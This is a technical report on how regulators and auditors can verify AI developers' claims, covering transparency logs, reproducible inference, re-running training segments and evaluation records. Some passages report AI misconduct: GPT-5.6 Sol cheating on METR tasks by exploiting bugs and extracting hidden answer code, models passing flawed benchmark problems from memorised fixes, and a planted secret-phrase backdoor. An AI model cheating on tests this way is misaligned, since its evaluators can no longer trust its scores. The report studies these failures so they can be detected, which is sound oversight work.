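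A witness is an outside party that compares a log's roots on behalf of readers. It remembers the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof with each new one, and countersigns the new root if the proof is valid. It handles only hashes, so it learns nothing about the entries and cannot vouch for their truth. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets readers require countersignatures from a quorum of witnesses before they rely on an inclusion proof. If there are five witnesses and every reader requires three signatures, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. This protection disappears if the regulator and the customers rely on separate sets of witnesses, because the developer can then show each set a different log.

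An Internet draft by Mih (2026) describes an arrangement in which the operator runs the log on its own machines and sends only signed summaries of the log's state to outside witnesses. This would suit a secretive developer, but there may not be many witnesses yet. In April 2026, transparency.dev, a website about logs of this kind, listed test witnesses run by a Google team and described the team's production witness as still in preparation.

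### Cost and detection tests

AuditWeave, an open-source Python library from July 2026, uses a hash chain to help auditors find the evidence behind an AI-assisted conclusion. It records six kinds of event: source documents, document retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions, and human sign-offs. Each event links to the events it relied on. An auditor who doubts a revenue figure of $4.2 million can follow the links back through the calculation to the exact ledger file, which the log identifies by its hash.

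In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) found that recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding an item to an ordinary list in memory. That is 93 times as long, but a call to a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the delay. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also built 2,000 logs and edited, moved, deleted or inserted one event in each, and the check detected the change every time.

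Nakrani presents this as a test of the code, since detection follows from the design of the chain. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave cannot on its own detect an insider who alters an event and then recomputes all the later hashes, and leaves publishing the last hash outside the system to future work. At the recording speed measured for long logs, an insider could rebuild a chain of 100,000 events in about four seconds. The check also compares each event only with its own hash and its predecessor's, so a log missing its last few events would presumably pass.

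### Whether the record has reached the disk

Records can also disappear without tampering. The operating system usually keeps data written to a file in memory for a while before storing it on disk, and a power failure in between erases it. Suppose a policy check allows an agent to delete a customer's files, the agent deletes them, and the machine crashes before the record of the permission reaches the disk. The files are then gone, with no record that the deletion was allowed.

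In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (August 2026), Beshane asks whether the evidence has reached durable storage before the system reports a decision. If the system reports first and stores the record afterwards, it cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash, and cryptography cannot remove this trade-off.

Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, returns a signed receipt for each policy decision. The receipt contains the request's identifier, a commitment to the stored record, a sequence number, and a field showing whether storage had finished. Beshane measured the overhead on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

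| Mode | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, perhaps still in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record forced to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | about 242 |

Most of the 16-millisecond delay is time spent queueing. With a single thread, the delay was about 4 milliseconds, and the number of decisions per second stayed the same because the prototype stores records one at a time to keep them in order. An agent that acts every few seconds could easily wait 4 milliseconds before each action, but a service that makes thousands of decisions a second could not use this design as it stands.

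The caller keeps the receipt and can later demand the matching record. The prototype also groups stored records into Merkle trees and signs each root together with a hash of the previous signed statement. This took 97 milliseconds for 100,000 records. After a restart, the prototype discards an incomplete final record but rejects a log with a gap or a damaged record in the middle. According to Beshane, a dishonest operator could still restore an older, valid copy of the whole log, sign two versions of it, or drop records that are not yet in a signed tree.

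The prototype replaced an earlier one whose published performance claims could not be reproduced with the released code. The earlier paper described a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, but the proof component in the code was unrelated to the policy decisions. Beshane removed that component and points out that a signature on a record does not prove that a model or policy ran correctly.

### Faithful copies of false entries

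A verifier who checks hashes, proofs and witness signatures can conclude that today's log entries are the ones the operator committed to earlier. These checks don't establish that an entry was true when written, that every event has an entry, or that whoever controlled the logging was honest.

If a faulty scoring script counts ten partial answers as refusals, the log will preserve the wrong total. An engineer could also test one checkpoint and enter the hash of another. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious client of their log "could insert garbage", and Beshane's prototype stores whatever model name, user and time the caller supplies, without checking them. Kao describes a less obvious risk in older systems, where an extra program has to translate existing logs into structured events before they are signed. If that program makes an error, the error is signed along with everything else.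 An intruder who takes over the logging machine can write anything from then on, but can't secretly change earlier entries if the root hash covering them has already left the machine.

An agent with write access to its own transcript could alter it, so engineers usually move the logging out of the agent's reach. The developer can place a gateway between the agent and its tools and record every request and reply there. The agent can still act without being recorded if it finds a route around the gateway. This setup protects the developer against its agents, but it does little for an outsider who distrusts the developer, because the developer controls the gateway. A signed attestation from a chip could reduce the need to trust the developer, though not remove it.

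Another response is to give the log, or at least its roots, to a separate custodian. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a neutral party that runs one ledger for several organisations. A custodian makes past records much harder to alter, but it can preserve only what the developer sends, and it might collude with the developer. Crosby and Wallach's scheme assumes at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt. A custodian that holds full transcripts, rather than only hashes, is also another place where secrets can leak.

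Publishing commitments early makes lying harder because a dishonest developer has to decide what to falsify before it knows what will matter. A company could hide its responsibility for an accident only if it had falsified the log beforehand. The developer in the refusal example could commit to the 500 requests, the scoring rule and the number of runs before testing, and to the results immediately afterwards. This would stop it from adjusting the rule to fit the answers, but it could still rehearse the test in private and commit to the plan only once it knew the model would pass.

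### What a published hash settles about the refusal claim

Suppose the developer makes one log entry containing the test settings, hashes of the checkpoint and the request file, and commitments to the answers and scores. On 3 March it publishes a root that covers the entry, signed by several witnesses, and on 10 March it releases the model. A year later, a regulator asks for the entry, the inclusion proof and the opened commitments. If they match the published root, the regulator can conclude that the test ended before release, unless the developer invented the results.

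The same entry helps the regulator check the claim that the developer tested the model it now serves, because the developer cannot have substituted a different hash after release. But a match with the weights file in use shows only that the entry identifies the right checkpoint. The developer could have recorded that hash in February next to 500 answers from a more cautious model. To check, the regulator would have to run the identified checkpoint on the same requests and compare the answers.

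## Re-running training and inference to check a record

Suppose the regulator loads the checkpoint that the log identifies, sends it the same 500 requests under the recorded settings, and finds that 60 of the answers are worded differently. The developer may have invented its results, or two computers may have rounded a few numbers differently. To tell which, the regulator has to know how much honest runs differ and decide in advance how close a match to require.

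### Exact matches, close matches and repeated findings

A run is bitwise reproducible if running it again from the same inputs gives exactly the same bits. The verifier then only has to compare two hashes, and any difference means something was not as declared. In reproduction within a tolerance, the verifier repeats the computation but allows numerical differences up to a set limit. To replicate a finding, researchers run a new experiment, often with other data or software, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

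If re-running the recorded checkpoint reproduced the 500 logged answers bit for bit, that would be very strong evidence that the answers came from it, but it would not show how the model handles other dangerous requests. The regulator could test that with 500 new requests. If the model refused 490 of them, that would be good evidence about its behaviour, but the developer could still have invented the original log.

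A failed replication doesn't show that the log is false either, particularly if outsiders can reach the model only over the internet. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users couldn't return to the earlier version.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Horace He from September 2025, illustrates this with three decimal digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a computer that keeps three digits stores 1,250. The order of the additions therefore matters:

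(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps for 10²⁰, so it disappears. He also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. He got 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

To run a language model, a graphics processor (GPU) has to add up thousands of products at a time. Small programs called kernels divide this work among the GPU's cores in a way that depends on how much work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores and rows of four numbers. If there is one row, the kernel gives each core half of it and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, the kernel can keep both cores busy with whole rows, so it computes each sum as ((a + b) + c) + d.

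The number of rows in the matrix depends on other customers, because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with traffic. Horace He showed that a GPU gave the same bits every time it repeated one multiplication 1,000 times, but the result for a single row changed when he put that row into a larger batch. He also showed that cores finishing in a random order, which engineers had often blamed for varying answers, are not the cause when a model answers a request.

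These differences usually affect only the last digits of a number. But a model picks each token by comparing scores, so when two scores almost tie, a change in the last digits can alter the choice and the text that follows. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion parameters. He set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero so that the model would always take the token with the highest score. The answers came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

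Training has a further source of variation, because some kernels that calculate how to adjust the weights add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Engineers can avoid this, but one widely used kernel of this kind then needs 40% more operations.

The hardware used can also change the result. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but the same run on another type gave a different model, even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that outputs can also change with the number of GPUs that share a model.

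Under fixed conditions, though, inference is quite repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that identical inputs gave bit-identical outputs as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format of the weights and the division among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions came from particular kernels for compressed weights. A developer who wants others to be able to repeat its refusal test should therefore log these conditions along with the prompts and seeds.

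### Repeatable inference and its price

He's remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. For most operations, this means always dividing the work the same way. Attention, the operation that uses information from earlier tokens, was harder because a long text has to be split among cores. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 one time and a different number of groups the next. He fixed the group size instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

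Other developers soon added the method to inference engines, the software that runs models for users. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for the engine SGLang. In 50 trials with one group of prompts, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode produced only one. The repeatable mode also works when the model picks tokens partly at random, because the same seed always leads to the same choice.

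A second engine, vLLM, has a similar mode that an operator must switch on. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page from 2026, the mode is still in beta. It supports recent chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and its developers have tested it on dozens of open models, the largest of them from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the first version on several small models for *Batch-invariance*, a student seminar note, and none of the models gave batch-invariant results.

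Measurements of the cost vary widely:

| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model | 26 s to 42 s (1.6 times) |
| LMSYS: average of six tests on a model of the same size | 1.34 times |
| Zhao, Yang and colleagues: one step of generation for 32 requests, batch-invariant kernels | 19.4 ms to 88.4 ms (4.6 times) |
| The same step with CoRun | 19.4 ms to 32.6 ms (1.7 times) |

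CoRun keeps the fast ordinary kernels and controls the batches instead. It processes each new prompt alone, then pads every generation batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, so that the kernels always divide the work the same way. For the same purpose, *Detent* (2026) holds constant the information the engine uses to choose among kernels.

In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced every request in its batch onto slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators use repeatable inference mostly for debugging and verification.

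*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for the whole path from pretraining to inference, and reports minimal overhead. This is a large developer's claim about its own software, but it suggests that a laboratory can largely avoid the slowdowns in the table if it designs its kernels for repeatability from the start.

The slowdown hardly matters for a release test. Running the 500 requests on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.4 chip-hours, so even a 4.6-fold slowdown would keep the total under two chip-hours. A developer could run its tests in a repeatable mode and still serve customers in a faster one. The regulator would need the same type of chip and the same software, because CoRun's guarantee, for example, does not cover other hardware, other kernel versions or other ways of dividing the model among GPUs.

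To make ordinary customer traffic repeatable, the developer can log the makeup of each batch. Baker and colleagues proposed storing the other requests in the batch, which would expose other customers' messages to the verifier. CoRun's experiments suggest a more private option. Most of the fast kernels that Zhao, Yang and colleagues examined gave a request the same result regardless of its position in a batch of a given shape. With such kernels, the developer might need to log only the batch shapes, and the verifier could fill the other positions with dummy requests.

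### Committing to a training run and repeating parts of it

A hash identifies a checkpoint, but as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, it reveals nothing about whether the stated training procedure produced that checkpoint. A verifier can find out by repeating parts of the training, provided the developer has prepared for this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the data in order, the code, the settings and the random seeds.
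2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Afterwards it publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the checkpoints' hashes.
3. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. For each one, the developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends and the data in between, with inclusion proofs.
5. The verifier runs the segment from the first checkpoint and compares its result with the second.

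As in the network scheme for rival states, the verifier reveals its choice only after the other side has committed to everything. The segments also have to form a single run. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires each segment to start where the previous one ended, the first checkpoint to match the declared starting model, and the last to match the model the developer delivers. Without these conditions, a developer could show honest segments from an unrelated run.

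A developer who freely chooses its own seeds could train several times and declare only the run it liked best. This would be harder if an outsider supplied part of the seed, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for the visa lottery.

The published figures for Olmo 3 give a rough idea of how much compute a check would take. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps would divide the larger model's main training run into 690 segments. At the measured speed, each segment would take about 1,130 chip-hours to repeat, or a little over an hour on 1,024 chips. Few verifiers have a cluster that large. Even if every segment matched the record, the check would not reveal a second training run that the developer never declared.

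### Proofs that others could forge

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind called Proof-of-Learning. The trainer keeps intermediate weights and a list of the data used at each step. The verifier repeats selected steps and accepts them if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the trainer's. It needs this tolerance because honest runs on different hardware produce different weights.

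Other researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could forge such proofs. Srivastava and colleagues cite several of these results and attribute the weakness to the errors that hardware differences introduce. Su and colleagues simulated a trainer who tries to change a model's answers to selected inputs while keeping its weights within the verifier's tolerance. With Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attack never succeeded when the verifier compared weights after every step. It succeeded in 31% of cases when the verifier compared them every 400 steps, and in all cases when it compared them every 2,000. With an image classifier, the attack succeeded in 60% of cases even when the verifier compared weights after every step. Su and colleagues tested only the comparison rule, not the complete Proof-of-Learning system.

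Proof-of-Training-Data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead checks whether the trainer used the declared data. A model tends to predict examples especially well just after training on them, so the saved checkpoints should show this effect for the declared batches. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method withstands several known attacks on Proof-of-Learning, but it works only for supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and depends on this effect, which may not always occur.

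Su and colleagues also used the memory effect to test for their simulated attack. The attack succeeded in 86% of cases, the same share as with no check. This is a harsh test of a method meant to verify data, because the dishonest trainer used the declared data and only added a small push in another direction, so the checkpoints would still show that the model had seen the right batches.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

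Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the tolerance. In their scheme, a client pays a company to train a model and accepts the result by default, which is why computer scientists call such schemes optimistic. A client who becomes suspicious asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the auditor gets a different Merkle root, the auditor and the company compare hashes further down their trees until they find the first segment on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then repeats only that segment to find out who is right.

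Re-running a computation to check a record works only if honest runs match exactly. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties compute in a more precise number format than the model needs and round after each layer. Rounding removes nearly all the hardware differences, because they begin in the last digits. It fails to remove them when a value is very close to the point where rounding changes direction. For example, if the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers produces 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

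Srivastava and colleagues used the method to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. It gave identical weights on all three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and about 95 for ResNet-50. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody knows in advance which values will need correcting.

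The scheme protects the client if at least one auditor is honest. The trainer has to give that auditor the data, the settings and, if it fine-tunes someone else's closed model, access to those weights. A dishonest trainer could choose its logged rounding decisions to its own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because each decision selects between two results that an honest run could have produced, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

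They also leave open how to apply the method to training spread over many machines, which includes every large training run today. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 model they used.

### Measuring how far honest runs differ

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, accepts a tolerance but measures it more carefully. It compares gradients, the numbers that tell the training software how to change each weight. Before the job begins, someone does a short run of honest training and repeats segments of it on several types of GPU. OVIG records the size of the differences between the honest gradients at many percentiles and sets the limits at three times those values. A dishonest change to only a few weights can be too small to notice in a single overall distance but still show up in the top percentiles.

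Su and colleagues calibrated OVIG's limits on ten GPU types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They tested OVIG on two language models (one of them Qwen3-4B), an image classifier and an image generator. In the language-model tests, the trainer usually updated only a small part of the model, such as 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. OVIG detected every case in which a trainer dropped a tenth of a batch, reused old gradients, computed in lower precision or altered the data. The simulated attack on selected answers succeeded in 86% of cases without a check but never under OVIG's limits, even with segments of 2,000 steps.

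The computation needed for a check depends on how much the verifiers repeat. For a fine-tuning job of one million steps, a committee of five that checked 5% of the segments added 14.3% to the computation. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of after every step reduced storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes (in binary units). Su and colleagues calculate that copying the trainer's rounding would add 4.75 times as much computation and need over 1,000 times as much storage in the same setting.

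OVIG's low overhead depends on the assumption that most committee members are honest, as is whoever calibrates the limits. It also assumes that the trainer will hand over checkpoints and data during an audit, since OVIG offers no privacy, and that the trainer cares about money, since the penalty for a failed segment is losing a deposit. OVIG covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's state.

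The same paper shows why a verifier can't rely on testing the finished model. Su and colleagues let an attacker manipulate an image classifier so that it gave chosen wrong answers for ten selected images. All ten manipulations worked, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Checking answers despite small differences

Repeating a model's answers takes much less computation than repeating its training. A verifier with the right hardware and settings can check whether the new answers match the recorded ones exactly. *Detent* mentions EigenAI, which audits answers by running the model again, and Hawkeye, which reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Hawkeye could help a verifier who doesn't own the developer's type of GPU.

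If the verifier can't reproduce the original run exactly, it needs a check that allows for numerical noise. The verifier gives the model the request and the complete logged answer, and computes the model's scores for the possible tokens at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the known tokens at once instead of one by one. The verifier then checks whether an honest run could have picked each logged token.

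Suppose the logged answer about Feynman continues with "New York City". In the verifier's run, "Queens" scores 14.02 and "New" scores 14.01 (invented scores). If scores from correct runs on different machines can differ by 0.05, the verifier should accept either word. If the log instead continues with "Boston", which scores 9, the logged text did not come from this model under these settings.

When the model picks tokens partly at random, the verifier also needs the seed. SGLang's repeatable mode adds a number derived from the seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the seed can compute the same numbers, so usually only one token is acceptable. Without the seed, almost any plausible token would pass, and a provider could substitute text from a cheaper model.

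TOPLOC and DiFR, both published in 2025, check inference by re-running the model. In DiFR, the verifier compares the provider's tokens with the tokens a trusted copy of the model would pick with the same seed. In TOPLOC, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers as it answers, and the verifier recomputes those numbers and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences.

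A provider that secretly serves a lower-precision copy of the weights is harder to catch than one that serves a different model, because the copy usually picks the same tokens. A single mismatch proves little, since two machines running the original weights can also produce different tokens. But if the copy produces mismatches more often than those machines do, the verifier can detect this by checking enough tokens.

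Near-ties also affect the refusal claim. If the first words of a refusal and of a compliant answer have almost the same score, a correct run can produce either, and the regulator cannot use the tolerance to tell which one the developer got. A dishonest developer could report the refusal every time. The regulator can work out the most refusals this could add by counting the requests with such near-ties. If there are three, the developer could have gained at most three refusals this way, which would not explain a jump from 480 to 490.

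### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments in a training run is false, and the verifier will recognise a false segment whenever it checks one. A random check misses with probability 1 − *f*. If there are many segments, *k* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so

P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For *f* = 1%, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the verifier needs about 3/*f* checks to reach this level.

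The formula assumes that the same segment can come up twice. A sensible verifier never checks a segment twice, and if there are *N* segments of which *m* are false, the exact probability is

P(caught) = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. With one false segment, this is simply *k*/*N*. For 10,000 segments, the verifier needs the following numbers of checks to reach 95%:

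| False segments | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 |
| 100 (1%) | 294 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,588 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the fraction of segments that are false, not on the length of the run, so dividing a run into many short segments reduces how much training must be repeated. For Olmo 3 with 690 segments, 300 checks would repeat 43% of the training. A checkpoint every 10 steps would give 69,000 segments, and 300 checks would repeat only 0.4% of the training, or about 3,400 chip-hours, but the checkpoints would take up about 31 petabytes.

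If the training is bitwise reproducible, the developer can save most of that space by storing a hash of the state every ten steps but a full checkpoint only every 1,000. When the verifier picks a segment, the developer recomputes its starting state from the last full checkpoint. For 300 random segments, this would mean repeating roughly a fifth of the training. A developer whose runs match only approximately can't use this method, because the hash of the recomputed state would not match the committed hash.

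More checks also mean more false alarms. In Su and colleagues' tests, the limits without the safety factor rejected up to 0.433% of honest steps. If false rejections are independent, an honest developer who faces 300 checks at that rate has a 73% chance of failing at least one. The safety factor of three lowered the rate, but OVIG still rejected 1.1% of honest segments in one case where the limits had been calibrated on a different dataset. A single failure should therefore lead to a second check, for example on other hardware, before anyone penalises the developer.

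### Where sampling works and where it fails

Random checks work well when a developer must falsify claims on a large scale to profit. A training company that wants to save a tenth of its costs has to skip about a tenth of the work, and 29 checks would probably expose it. If a provider answers 5% of its traffic with a cheaper model, a verifier who can repeat the logged answers needs about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it.

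Random checks are a poor defence against a change that needs only one segment. A developer might train briefly on examples that make the model obey a secret phrase. If this falls within one of 10,000 segments, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Similarly, when OVIG's committee checks 25 of 500 segments, it has a 95% chance of missing a single false one. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit from the trainer to deter cheating. In their example, the trainer has to deposit about $493 if 5% of the work is checked, and about $2,436 if 1% is checked. The deposit must also grow with the trainer's potential gain from cheating, which would be very hard to estimate for a hidden loyalty in a widely used model.

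Verifiers can improve on purely random sampling. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so they could re-run all of it and sample only the rest of training. They could also check segments that look odd, such as those around a restart or a jump in the model's error. They should still check random segments as well, because a developer can predict which segments will look suspicious and keep violations out of them.

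All of these checks require running the actual weights. A developer unwilling to share the weights could let the verifier work on its premises, or use proofs and trusted hardware to support a claim without a re-run.

The regulator should repeat all 500 answers in the refusal test rather than a sample, since this takes less than half a chip-hour. If a developer had falsified 10 answers to report 490 refusals instead of 480, a random check of 100 answers would miss all 10 about 10% of the time. If all 500 match, the regulator can accept that the answers came from the recorded checkpoint under the recorded settings, but not that the developer scored them correctly or reported every run.

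## Evaluation records and what a score can support

Even when all 500 answers match the log, the regulator has to decide what a 98% score implies about the model in use.

### What an evaluation record should contain

An evaluation record should let another tester repeat the test and let someone who disagrees with the scoring rescore the same answers. Each item in the table guards against a particular mistake.

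| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot: a hash of the weights, or a version that the provider will not change | Readers credit one version with another version's score |
| Harness: code, tools, context handling, filters and limits | Readers mistake a change in the software for a change in the model |
| Prompts: standing instructions and the exact text of each request | Another tester words the requests differently and gets a different refusal rate |
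| Sampling settings: temperature, seed, reasoning effort, maximum length of an answer | A length limit cuts off an answer before the harmful part, and the scorer counts it as safe |
| Scorer: the rule or program, its version, and the score for each answer | Two testers disagree about an answer that begins with a refusal and then gives instructions |
| Attempts: how many per request, and how the tester combined them | "Solved" may mean solved once in ten tries |
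| Every run, including pilots and discarded runs, with the reason for discarding each | The developer reports only its luckiest run |
| Transcripts | Nobody can tell a refusal from a crash, or a solution from a cheat |

A score can depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Testers often report this "at least once" figure, and a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can mistake an unreliable model for a reliable one.

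Published results seldom come with this information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or maximum output length. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none. In the larger live version of the collection, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results lack at least one applicable setting, most often the maximum output length. These figures cover only published information, so developers may have kept more in their own files.

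Even the name of a benchmark can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues traced a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, to the advanced part of a smaller version called MATH-500.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

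| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

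OpenAI had pointed out these features in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

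Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. But people who saw only the numbers compared scores from different setups. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

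The higher score also has a less complete record. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter carries from one request to the next, so an outsider who wanted to know how Astra solved a game would need to get part of the transcript from OpenAI.

### How to count cheating

A tester can also get very different scores from a single set of runs. METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

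METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because the exclusion left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

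Each way of counting has a drawback. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Marking it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Better records can't be used to determine which rule is right, but METR could calculate all three figures because it knew which attempts involved cheating. A reader with only a list of passes and failures could have calculated only the figure under METR's usual rule. Even METR's figures depend on its ability to detect cheating, since undetected cheating counts as an honest success.

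### Faults in the test itself

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was until recently a standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem comes from a real issue in a public project. The model changes the code to fix the issue. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check whether the change works.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

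In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality outside the problem description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

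The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. Still, 82 problems are about 16% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, along with the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which means these were in their training data. A verifier who re-ran the tests would get the same passes, but would need the transcripts or a record of the training data to find the cause.

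OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks too. Testers who keep the result for each task can at least recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks.

### Reading transcripts

Testers can find many faults by reading transcripts, but there are often too many transcripts to read in full. In a research update, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described examining 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long, from its cybersecurity tests. Nine models from two developers had each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

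The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts. They then used programs to measure the length of every transcript and count the types of message and the tools used. Finally, they had another model search some of the transcripts for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible.

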